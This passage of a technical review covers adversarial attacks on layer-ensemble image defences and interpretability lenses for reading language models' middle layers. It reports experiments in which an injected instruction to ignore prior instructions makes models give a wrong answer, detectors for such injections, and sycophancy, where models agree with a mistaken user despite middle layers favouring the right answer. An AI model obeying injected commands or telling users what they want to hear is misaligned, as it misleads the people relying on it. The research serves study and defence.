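Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, showed that this test was too weak. They rebuilt the system, which classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and attacked it with brightness changes limited to 0.2 of the full range. An attack on the first layer alone reduced its accuracy to 88.9%, while one that took all the layers into account reduced it to 17.4%.

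### CrossMax

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to make the vote itself harder to sway. The usual way to combine several classifiers is to average their logits, but an attacker then only has to fool one of them strongly enough to outweigh the rest. Their alternative, CrossMax, borrows an idea from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that a single extreme bid has little effect on the price. It has three steps:

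1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits. Its top class now scores 0, so a layer cannot dominate just by producing large numbers.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it. This stops one class from dominating.
3. For each class, take the middle score across the layers. The class with the highest result wins.

For many layers of one network, they use the third-highest score in step 3 instead of the middle one because the early layers are less accurate. The table shows the steps applied to a picture of a lion that an attacker has altered so that the last layer strongly favours "zebra". Each cell lists the scores for lion, zebra and antelope.

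| | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early layer | 4, 2, −1 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −3 |
| Middle layer | 5, 2, 3 | 0, −3, −2 | 0, −3, 0 |
| Last layer | 1, 12, 0 | −11, 0, −12 | −11, 0, −10 |
| Combined | Average: 3.3, 5.3, 0.7 | | Middle score: 0, −2, −3 |

The average gives zebra because of the single logit of 12, while CrossMax gives lion. To change the CrossMax result, the attacker would have to fool another layer.

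In this small example, using the middle value of the raw logits would also have given lion, but the subtractions seemed to matter in practice. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined ten separately trained ResNet-18s and altered the images by up to 4/255, accuracy was 4% without the subtractions, 22% with both, and 0% with both in the reverse order.

CrossMax alone was not enough to withstand changes up to the usual limit of 8/255. On an ordinary ResNet152, combining the layers this way preserved some accuracy for changes of up to 5/255, compared with about 3/255 for the output or for a plain average. The full defence therefore also gives the network four copies of each image at different resolutions, each with random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. The next table gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly after an attack within 8/255.

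| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several resolutions, output only | 41 | 25 |
| The same, with CrossMax across the layers | 53 | 46 |
| Three such networks combined with CrossMax | 72 | 48 |
| Best earlier result from other researchers | 74 | 43 |

On these figures, the intermediate layers added 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100. The 72% required three networks and was measured on only 128 images, so its margin of error is about 8 points either way. The results are still notable because the best earlier networks relied on adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation, and this defence did not. Adding a little adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%.

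### A stronger test

Such a figure is only an upper limit on robustness. It counts the images for which the test failed to find a change that works, and a better search may find one. For *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the networks again using Fort and Lakshminarayanan's public code. The original tests gave accuracies of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Stronger tests in the paper's 2025 revision reduced these to 11% and 14% within the same 8/255 limit.

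The original tests were too weak because they relied on the gradient to find harmful changes. The random alterations to the input and the CrossMax step made the gradient unreliable, so the search often failed even though harmful changes existed. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by modifying the network so that every image was certain to have a harmful change nearby. The original test found one only 60% of the time. Known methods, adapted to the defence, did much better.

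This also casts doubt on the comparisons that favoured CrossMax. If the step hides harmful changes from the search, the rise from 4% to 22% may partly measure how well it hides them. No one has tested the 72% figure in this way, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release the larger models. But those models use the same random changes and CrossMax step, so there is little reason to trust the figure.

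The November 2024 version of the evaluation reported that accuracy fell almost to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced this to a programming error that let the changes accumulate over successive rounds, up to 160/255 instead of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected tests.

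Fort also reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that uses all 54 layers. That could well be true without contradicting Zhang and colleagues, who tested a different model, but it is still less than half of the original 48%. Fort adds that some successful attacks on this model also change what people see. At a lecture, he showed altered images of a house and the sea with a short list of possible classes, and most of the audience chose "road" and "mountain", as the model did. Two images are too few to show how common this is. Zhang and colleagues found that some changes in their own altered images resembled the false class and others did not.

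The stronger tests refute the idea that a vote among layers protects a network from someone who attacks all of them together. The layers do not fail independently, and a single small change can mislead enough of them at once to change the result of the vote. The finding that an attack on the output leaves most earlier probes right still stands. Fort and Lakshminarayanan obtained it on an ordinary network, without CrossMax or random changes to the input. Their attacks reduced accuracy at the attacked layer to zero, so a weak attack can't explain the result. Other networks show the same pattern to varying degrees.

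Disagreement between layers can therefore still serve as a warning, like Kaya and colleagues' confusion score, if the attacker considers only the output. Almalik and colleagues compared the probabilities from all their classifiers and told successfully altered images from ordinary ones with an average AUROC of 0.93 for four of their five attack methods. For the fifth, on retina images, it was 0.76. Sun and colleagues detected 80% to 83% of altered images by checking how closely an image followed the typical path of any class through the layers.

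An informed attacker can weaken this warning too. Papernot and McDaniel's system gives each prediction a credibility score, which is low when few of the neighbours' labels support the prediction. The score averaged 0.66 on unaltered digits. In one attack, Sitawarin and Wagner altered digits so that the system classified fewer than 1% of them correctly, but the score still averaged 0.38. They found that no threshold on the score would catch most of their altered images without also rejecting many unaltered ones.

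## How are predictions read from the middle of a language model?

Adding a classifier to each layer is harder in a language model than in an image network because there are so many classes. The model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and vocabularies range from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to more than 250,000 in BLOOM. A linear probe needs a row of weights for each token at every layer. The design of a transformer makes it possible to avoid adding these weights by reusing the classifier that the model already has at its output.

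At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

This is the same x + r(x) form as a ResNet block, although F_l can also use earlier positions in the text. After the last layer, the model computes the logits by normalising the list and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column for each token. The usual normalisation, LayerNorm, shifts and rescales the numbers so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, then applies a learned scale and shift.

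### The logit lens

For any layer l, the final state is h_l plus all the updates still to come. The logit lens simply leaves those updates out:

LogitLens(h_l) = LayerNorm(h_l) W_U

The top token in a logit lens reading is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit the method to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who introduced it in 2020. Nostalgebraist found that GPT-2's readings moved fairly steadily through the layers towards the final prediction.

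A toy model has two numbers in its residual stream and a vocabulary of three tokens, "the", "Paris" and "London". Their columns in W_U are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 1). The input is "The capital of France is". The state after layer 1 is (2, 1), so the logit for "the" is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4. Layer 2 then adds (−1, 1), and layer 3 adds (0, 1).

| State | Logits (the, Paris, London) | Probabilities | Top token |
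| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After layer 1: (2, 1) | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | the |
| After layer 2: (1, 2) | 2, 4, 2 | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 | Paris |
| After layer 3: (1, 3) | 2, 6, 3 | 0.02, 0.94, 0.05 | Paris |

The example skips LayerNorm because, with only two numbers, it would turn every state here into either (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

W_U is not guaranteed to give sensible results for a state in the middle of the network, but it helps that each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether these updates push the state towards a better prediction. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model, each layer's update pointed in a direction that lowers the loss at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) of at most 0.05 in magnitude. That is still far more than chance would produce among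 millions of dimensions, and it fits the many small corrections that the ResNet probes suggested.

### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. On a sample text, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction was often the current input token, which is rarely a plausible next token.

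Even a lens that gives plausible tokens can favour some of them systematically. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large amount of text, did the same for the final output, and compared the two averages using the KL divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log₂(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the output's average probability for token v, and q(v) is the lens's. The divergence is 0 if p and q match. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even though the lens included the model's last layer to improve its predictions. At 4 bits, the lens gives a typical token about a sixteenth of the probability that the output does. For comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is about 75 times the size, is 0.0068 bits.

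One cause of the bias is that the missing updates may not average to zero. If the later layers add roughly the same amount to every state, whatever the text, the model's output can depend on that constant, but the logit lens leaves it out.

Another problem is representation drift, in which different layers may represent the same feature differently. Belrose and colleagues compared layers by their covariance matrices, which record how the numbers in the stream vary together. The matrices were less similar the farther apart the layers were, and the final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those just before it. A few dimensions with very high variance can make this problem worse. In Pythia 12B, two such dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison unless removed.

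Suppose layer 1 of the toy model stores its two numbers in the opposite order from the later layers, so that (2, 1) at layer 1 means what (1, 2) means after layer 2. The logit lens then gives "the" at layer 1, although the state already contains everything needed to predict "Paris". A switch from "the" to "Paris" could therefore mean that the model's prediction has changed, or only that the model has stored the same prediction in a different format.

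### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct for both problems with a learned map at each layer:

TunedLens(h_l) = LayerNorm(A_l h_l + b_l) W_U

The list b_l can stand in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A_l converts the layer's format into the one W_U takes as input. In the toy model, a matrix that swaps the two numbers turns (2, 1) into (1, 2), and the lens then gives "Paris" at layer 1.

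The model and its unembedding matrix stay frozen. Training starts with A_l as the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, so the tuned lens begins close to the logit lens. Training then adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final probabilities to the lens's. The tuned lens has far fewer weights than a full linear probe. Pythia 12B's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so A_l has about 26 million entries, compared with about 260 million for a probe with a row for each token in the vocabulary. When Belrose and colleagues trained a new unembedding matrix for each layer instead, training took much longer and often gave worse predictions. A full set of tuned lenses takes less than an hour to train on a machine with eight GPUs.

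The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and much lower bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B. It also made predictions from intermediate layers usable on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A lens can still work after its model is trained further. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA. On chat data it did as well as a lens trained on Vicuna, and on general text its divergence from the output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that lens's.

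### A lens trained to agree

Lower perplexity shows that the tuned lens predicts text better, but it is trained to match the model's final output, whether or not that output is correct. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is" and the model's final output gives 0.7 to "Sydney" and 0.3 to "Canberra". A lens that gives the same probabilities has a loss of 0. One that gives 0.1 to "Sydney" and 0.9 to "Canberra" has a loss of about 1.5 bits, even though its top answer is correct. A probe trained on the true next token, "Canberra", would have a lower loss with the second set of probabilities.

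Belrose and colleagues deliberately trained the tuned lens to match the model's own output rather than true labels, because a probe trained on true labels may learn to work out things from the representation that the model itself hasn't learned. The lens therefore estimates what the model will predict, whether or not that prediction is correct. High agreement between the lens and the output is weak evidence that the model has already computed its answer by that layer, since the lens may be predicting the result of later computation from early clues. Disagreement is more informative because it occurs even though the lens was trained to avoid it.

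In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found signs of such anticipation in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of their questions required the model to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

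### When does a prediction settle?

Prediction depth is the layer from which all later readings match the final prediction. With a tuned lens, we can measure it without training a separate classifier for each task. Belrose and colleagues did this for Pythia 12B on eleven multiple-choice tasks. They also used 143 copies of the model saved during training to find when its answer to each question stopped changing.

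If the model's prediction for a question settled late in the network, it also tended to settle late in training, as Baldock and colleagues had found for images. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive for all eleven tasks, ranging from 0.16 on RTE, which tests whether one sentence implies another, to 0.66 on PiQA, which has questions about everyday physical problems. With the logit lens, the correlations ranged from −0.34 to 0.62, so the choice of lens can reverse the sign of the result. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight tasks.

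Belrose and colleagues treat prediction depth as a measure of difficulty, but these results only partly support this. On QNLI, which has two possible answers, the model was right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing, yet the correlation was 0.41. On LogiQA, which has four, it was right 21% of the time, and the correlation was 0.50. Questions can't be easy for a model that is guessing, so a low depth on these tasks may instead mean that a question's wording strongly favours one answer, which the model then gives from early in training and from an early layer.

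Memorisation may also make predictions settle at earlier layers. When Pythia 12B reads the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the tuned lens gives very confident predictions at early layers after "It was the best of times".

The sequence of readings can also help detect unusual prompts. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some ending with a sentence that told it to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the tuned lens's probabilities for the possible answers at every layer and gave them to a standard outlier detector trained only on normal prompts. The detector separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, and its AUROC on the other four was between 0.64 and 0.81. However, a simpler method, which measured how far a single middle layer's representation was from normal ones, did at least as well on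 eight of the nine tasks. The attack also used nearly the same sentence every time, so both methods may have detected only the odd text, and nothing about how the model changed its answer.

### Guess, then refine

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) gave four models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They used the tuned lens to record the top token at every layer, then grouped these tokens by how common they are in English Wikipedia.

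The first layers favoured common tokens. The ten most frequent tokens, such as "the" and punctuation marks, make up about a quarter of the text. They accounted for more than 75% of the top readings at layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, but about a third of its final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent made up about 10% of the early readings and roughly 40% of the final predictions.

Most early predictions changed by the final layer. When the top token at layer 1 was one of the ten most frequent tokens, the final prediction differed about 80% of the time. When it was outside the hundred most frequent, the final prediction differed almost every time. This implies an overall agreement rate of roughly 15% to 20% at layer 1. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine" because the model first predicts common tokens, when it has little information about the context, and then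 replaces them as information accumulates.

They add three case studies of how models use the later layers.

For multiple-choice questions, they put four solved examples in the prompt and tracked how the model ranked the possible answers at each layer. In the first half of the network, the valid options (A to D, or "positive" and "negative") rose to the top of the ranking. In the second half, the model chose between them. In the intermediate layers, Pythia-6.9B ranked some options higher regardless of the question. On sentiment questions, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer.

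They tested the two stages without a lens by copying the state at the answer position from a sentiment question into the same layer of a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when they copied the state in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so in a later one. In three of the models, this change came near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B it did not, partly because the lens continued to rank "neutral" highly although it was not an option. The test is good evidence that the later layers fix the set of possible answers at the answer position, but weaker evidence about how the model chooses among them.

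In the second case study, the models completed facts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in". In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, one-token answers first became the top prediction at layer 15 on average. For three-token answers, the first token did so around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens appear at earlier layers because the preceding tokens make them easier to predict, as "New York" does for "City". The difference between short and long answers is harder to interpret. Tokenisers give common words a single token and split rare ones, so longer answers may appear later because they are rarer names. When the model recalled a wrong fact, long answers did not need more layers than short ones.

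The third case study grouped ordinary predictions by part of speech. Determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5, but nouns, verbs and adjectives only around layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that easy tokens need less computation. However, if a lens predicts "the" for most texts at layer 1, it will match the final prediction whenever that is "the". Early agreement on common words is therefore partly a result of these early guesses, and doesn't show that the model had already computed those predictions.

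### Does the model guess, or does the lens?

Whether early layers appear to favor common tokens depends on the lens. With the logit lens, Gupta and colleagues found that rare tokens dominated the early layers. They attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode those layers. That is plausible, because nearly all of the vocabulary is rare, so meaningless readings will mostly be rare tokens. But the common tokens found with the tuned lens could also be an artifact of the method.

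If a layer contained nothing that helps predict the next token, the best the tuned lens could do would be to ignore the text and always output the model's average probabilities. It would then have no bias by the measure above, but its top token would always be the most common one, and that "guess" would come entirely from the lens's training.

Gupta and colleagues give three reasons to think that this isn't what happened. First, the tuned lens's average probability for each token matches the final output's. That rules out a lens that exaggerates common tokens, but a lens that didn't use the text at all would match just as well. Second, they argue that a fault in the lens's training would show up at every layer, since each layer's lens has the same loss. But a lens would rely on averages only where it has no better information, which is most likely in the early layers. Third, they retrained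 the lens with the influence of "the" on the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. So common tokens don't dominate merely because the lens is trained on them more often, but the experiment doesn't show how much the lens uses the text.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this more directly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about the first third of the network, A_l was close to the identity matrix, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b_l, which is the same for every text. When they removed b_l, the two lenses gave nearly the same readings. They concluded that the tuned lens is "ignoring the input" in these layers.

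That may not hold for the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, and their figures suggest that it is at most part of the explanation there. The token "the" makes up 4% to 5% of the text, so a lens that always gave "the" would probably match the final prediction much less often than the 20% they observed for common tokens. The first layers of Pythia-6.9B seem to contain some useful information, perhaps about which tokens tend to follow the current one. Still, describing early layers as guessing is only partly justified. Later layers clearly change the readings, but the model never has to output the early readings, and the lens results don't show that it computes them.

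### Removing layers instead of reading them

Another way to learn what layers do is to remove them and measure how the model's predictions change. Belrose and colleagues removed each layer of Pythia 6.9B in turn. Removing the first layer badly damaged the predictions, while removing any other had little effect. So the model depends most on its first layer, even though that layer's readings are among those that least resemble the final output.

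In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that the effect of removing layers depends on how the model is tested. They removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both on MMLU, the same multiple-choice exam that Gupta and colleagues used. When they scored each model by which option it gave the highest probability, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle or deep layers also caused large losses.

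The first result doesn't fit well with Gupta and colleagues' two stages. If the second half of the network determines the answer, removing one of its layers should do some harm. The most likely explanation is that many layers contribute to the answer, so the others can compensate for a missing one. Reading a layer shows when an answer becomes visible, while removing it shows whether the model can work without it, so the two methods can disagree.

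The effect of removing a layer also depends on the task. When Llama 3.1 8B had to find a stored value by its key, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while removing a later layer had little effect. Choosing a sensible ending for an everyday story also relied mainly on early layers. Middle and deep layers mattered much more on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing. Removing certain layers of Qwen3-8B, such as layers 6, 23 and 35, lowered accuracy by more than 50 points.

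Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning relies on the deeper layers. But the length of the answers may explain part of the difference. If removing a layer adds a fatal error to one token in 200, a single-token answer is almost unaffected, but a 200-token solution has a 63% chance of containing at least one such error. The important layers also vary between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, written reasoning depended most on early and middle layers, and the deepest ones mainly added stability.

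### Reading more than the next token

The logit lens and the tuned lens both describe a state in terms of the next token, but a state can contain much more information. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) cites earlier findings that a single state contains information about tokens several positions ahead, and that multilingual models pass through a stage resembling English before they produce another language.

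Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to find some of this other content. It estimates how a small change to the state at layer l would change the final states at the same position and all later ones. These effects form a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, and averaging it over 1,000 pieces of text gives one matrix J_l for each layer. The lens is then

softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

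where norm is the model's final normalisation. If J_l is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The top tokens are words that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers. The last layers then switched to the rest of the word, and the final prediction contained no trace of the arithmetic.

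They then compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where the model had to compute a known intermediate idea that appeared in neither the prompt nor the next token. The Jacobian lens found the idea most reliably in all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. The tuned lens came last. At predicting the model's next token, however, the tuned lens was best at every depth and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network. Each lens does well at the job it was built for, so it makes little sense to call any one the most accurate in general.

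The same is true when researchers use the lenses to change a model's output. In *MicroLens* (2026), adding a token's logit-lens direction to the last position at early layers made the model produce that token, while adding its Jacobian-lens direction there almost always failed. The Jacobian-lens direction worked better for replacing one fact with another inside a computation.

The Jacobian lens can only identify ideas that have a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such content or the lens misses it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the lens's averaged matrix to the best linear readout, but also identifies errors that arise because real networks are nonlinear and their states are not normally distributed. *A Review of Anthropic's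 Global Workspace Paper* recommends the lens mainly as a source of hypotheses and predicts many false positives.

All three lenses can also miss relevant information, because each applies a fixed linear map before the model's own output stage. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives the example of an attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between positions. The logit lens and the tuned lens both give the head a low score if what it adds to the stream points to the answer only after a later layer transforms it.

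*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a larger gap for function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task when researchers add them to the residual stream. In one Llama model, such a vector made the model name countries' capitals with 88% accuracy, but the logit lens found the right answer only 5.6% of the time. The gap appeared in 14 combinations of task and model, and a version of the tuned lens closed it in only one. That version could rescale each number in the stream but not combine different numbers, so it couldn't even have undone the swap in the toy model. A full tuned lens might do better. But a function vector may represent the task of naming a capital without representing any particular city, and then no lens could read the answer from it.

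## Can a language model's middle layers be right when its answer is wrong?

A misleading prompt can make a language model fail on a question it would otherwise get right. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested whether the correct answer still appears in the middle layers before the later ones replace it. They used fourteen text classification datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or sorting news by topic, and tested eight pretrained models and three versions finetuned to follow instructions.

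Each prompt showed up to 40 solved examples before the question. The researchers either labeled all the examples correctly or swapped the labels consistently, so that every positive review carried the label "Negative" and every negative review "Positive". GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, answered 65.5% of questions correctly after correct examples and 37.4% after wrong ones, a gap of 28 points. The gap was 15 points with random labels and 12 when only half the labels were wrong. The model was copying the examples and not just making random errors, since on tasks with three or more classes it gave the swapped label about twice as often after 40 wrong examples as with no examples.

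### The critical layer

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to read a prediction at every layer. Accuracy with correct examples and accuracy with wrong ones were similar through the early layers, then diverged. The researchers call this point the critical layer and locate it where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, it fell between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy improved if the examples were correct and declined if they were wrong. The divergence came at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B.

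A model may favour one label regardless of the text, so Halawi and colleagues corrected for this when they measured accuracy. With two classes, they counted a reading as correct if the right label's probability was above its median across the dataset. A constant preference for "Positive" therefore can't explain the decline.

They also removed the late layers altogether, which is the same as using the logit lens reading at the last remaining layer. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

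| Model (layers kept) | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, late layers removed | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, late layers removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J (16 of 28) | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL (30 of 48) | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX (32 of 44) | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Removing GPT-J's late layers raised its score by 10 points after wrong examples and lowered it by 1.5 after correct ones. The other two models gained about 3 points and 1 point. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these two smaller gains could be due to chance.

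Even in GPT-J, wrong examples also made the middle layers less accurate. With the late layers removed, accuracy was still 16 points lower after wrong examples than after correct ones. The late layers therefore account for about 12 points of the original 28-point gap. The prediction at layer 16 was wrong more than half the time.

### How general is the effect?

In every model, Halawi and colleagues found a layer that beat the full network on most datasets after wrong examples. Wins ranged from 11 of the 16 datasets (two of which were toy datasets) in four models to all 16 in Llama-2-7B. Eleven wins is weak evidence, because 16 coin tosses would produce at least 11 heads about one time in ten, and because the researchers probably chose the layers after seeing the results, since the chosen layers range from layer 5 in one model to layer 36 in another. The effect also varied with the wording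 of the prompt. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, accuracy after wrong examples rose and then fell across the layers for ten of the fifteen prompt formats. Four formats did not show this pattern, and one gave poor results with both correct and wrong examples.

The effect doesn't depend on the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens is unreliable. On SICK, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy peaked at an early layer in all three models when the prompt contained wrong examples, then fell to chance by the output.

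*In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that logit lens accuracy in Llama-3.2-1B was close to 100% at layers 9 to 11 of 16, whether or not the examples had misleading labels. By layer 14, it had fallen to 0% with misleading labels and to 49% in the control condition, so the misleading labels can explain only about half of the drop. The paper also used activation patching, which copies a layer's state from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. The effect appeared at a similar depth, but the largest effect of any single layer was only 6.7%.

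It is also debatable whether GPT-J's answers are errors. If 40 examples label every positive review "Negative", a careful reader might conclude that the labels have swapped meanings and answer accordingly. Halawi and colleagues tested this on SST-2 by replacing the labels with "A" and "B". If the model were only learning a code, its intermediate layers should give the same results with arbitrary letters as with real words. Accuracy declined in the later layers with both, but stopping early gave better than chance accuracy only with the real words. This shows that the middle layers use the ordinary meaning of the labels, but not that the later layers are wrong to adopt the meaning given in the prompt.

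### Heads that copy false labels

The late layers of GPT-J lower accuracy after wrong examples mostly through their attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text. Removing only these heads raised accuracy from 37.4% to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the whole layers. Removing only the feedforward parts raised it to 38.0%.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. Previous research had described "induction heads", which find an earlier passage similar to the current one and copy what came next. A false induction head does this with wrong labels. In one toy task, the examples label vegetables as "sport". When the model reaches "beet", a false induction head attends to the labels that followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and makes "sport" more probable.

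To find these heads, the researchers measured how much attention each head gives to the labels of examples from the same class as the question, then subtracted the average attention it gives to the labels of each other class. Suppose there are three classes and the question is about a vegetable. A head that gives 0.6 of its attention to the labels of vegetable examples and 0.1 to the labels of each of the other two classes scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers.

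The researchers removed the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads. This reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% over the fourteen datasets, and lowered accuracy after correct examples by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. The five heads had been chosen using the toy task alone, so they must do something similar across many tasks. The gap shrank less with other kinds of error, by 31% for random labels and 15% when half the labels were wrong.

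This is good evidence that a few heads cause part of the effect in GPT-J, but most of the gap remains when they are removed. The explanation may not apply to every model. In GPT-NeoX, removing all the late heads lowered accuracy after wrong examples from 45.2% to 44.4%.

### Injected instructions

An attacker can also mislead a model with a direct command. In a preliminary test on eight tasks, Halawi and colleagues told GPT-NeoX to ignore its previous instructions and output "NONE". Stopping at layer 20 gave better accuracy than running the full model, as it had when the prompt contained wrong examples.

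If the later layers change the answer under attack, the sequence of readings across layers might reveal the attack. Belrose and colleagues based their detector for injected instructions on this idea. The detector was almost perfect on five tasks, and on three of those the attack had reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Detection was weaker on three sets of science questions, where the model still answered between 25% and 63% correctly. This pattern might mean that the detector responds to the change of answer.

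However, detecting these attacks didn't generally require following the prediction from layer to layer. The simpler method, which looks at a single middle layer and doesn't use the predicted answers, was also perfect on the same five tasks and weaker on the science questions. The readings did better only on ARC-Challenge (AUROC 0.81 compared with 0.57). On MC TACO, a set of questions about time, the simpler method was perfect and the readings reached 0.74 at best.

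### Agreeing with a mistaken user

A model may also give a wrong answer because the user has stated a wrong opinion, a tendency known as sycophancy. Whether the middle layers favour the correct answer in these cases seems to depend on the model. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), the logit lens leaned most towards the correct answer at 73% of the depth in Gemma-2-2B and 94% in Mistral-7B, but less at the output. In Llama-3.1-70B, the lean was strongest at the last layer. The three models differ in family as well as size, so size may not explain the difference.

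Activation patching offers a more direct test. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) uses it at the layer where predictions with and without the user's opinion differ most. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses it to find where the answer to the plain question first becomes available. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching had almost no effect up to layer 16 but a large effect by layer 18. This is consistent with the logit lens, which at layer 16 gave the correct option a probability of 0.23, about the 0.25 expected by chance. The same change occurred after layer 17 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and layer 27 in Gemma-2-9B. Before those layers, the models do not seem to have a correct answer to override.

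Late layers also correct mistakes. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) studies questions where the middle layers favour a wrong answer and the late layers change it to the right one, so always using the middle layers' answer would get these questions wrong. The paper reports that readings from the intact model can identify these questions and predict which answers will fail after structural damage to the model, but not after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely.

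### Probes and stated answers

Halawi and colleagues point out that a correct logit lens reading is stronger evidence than a correct linear probe. The lens uses the same directions as the model's output stage, while a probe can use any pattern that helps predict the label. Still, most research on whether language models contain more correct information than they output relies on probes trained on true labels.

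When such a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the model may have computed the right answer but failed to output it. The probe may also be better calibrated, for instance because it learned in training where to set the threshold between yes and no. Or it may have learned to do the task itself, or to recognise correct answers by superficial cues.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). The paper reduced every question to two options, so when the probe and the model disagreed, exactly one was right. The table gives GPT-J's accuracies in per cent. The last column uses a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities.

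| Dataset | Model's answer | Probe | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

These probes read the last layer, and probes on other layers gave similar results. A probe can therefore disagree with the output even when no late layer has overridden an earlier one.

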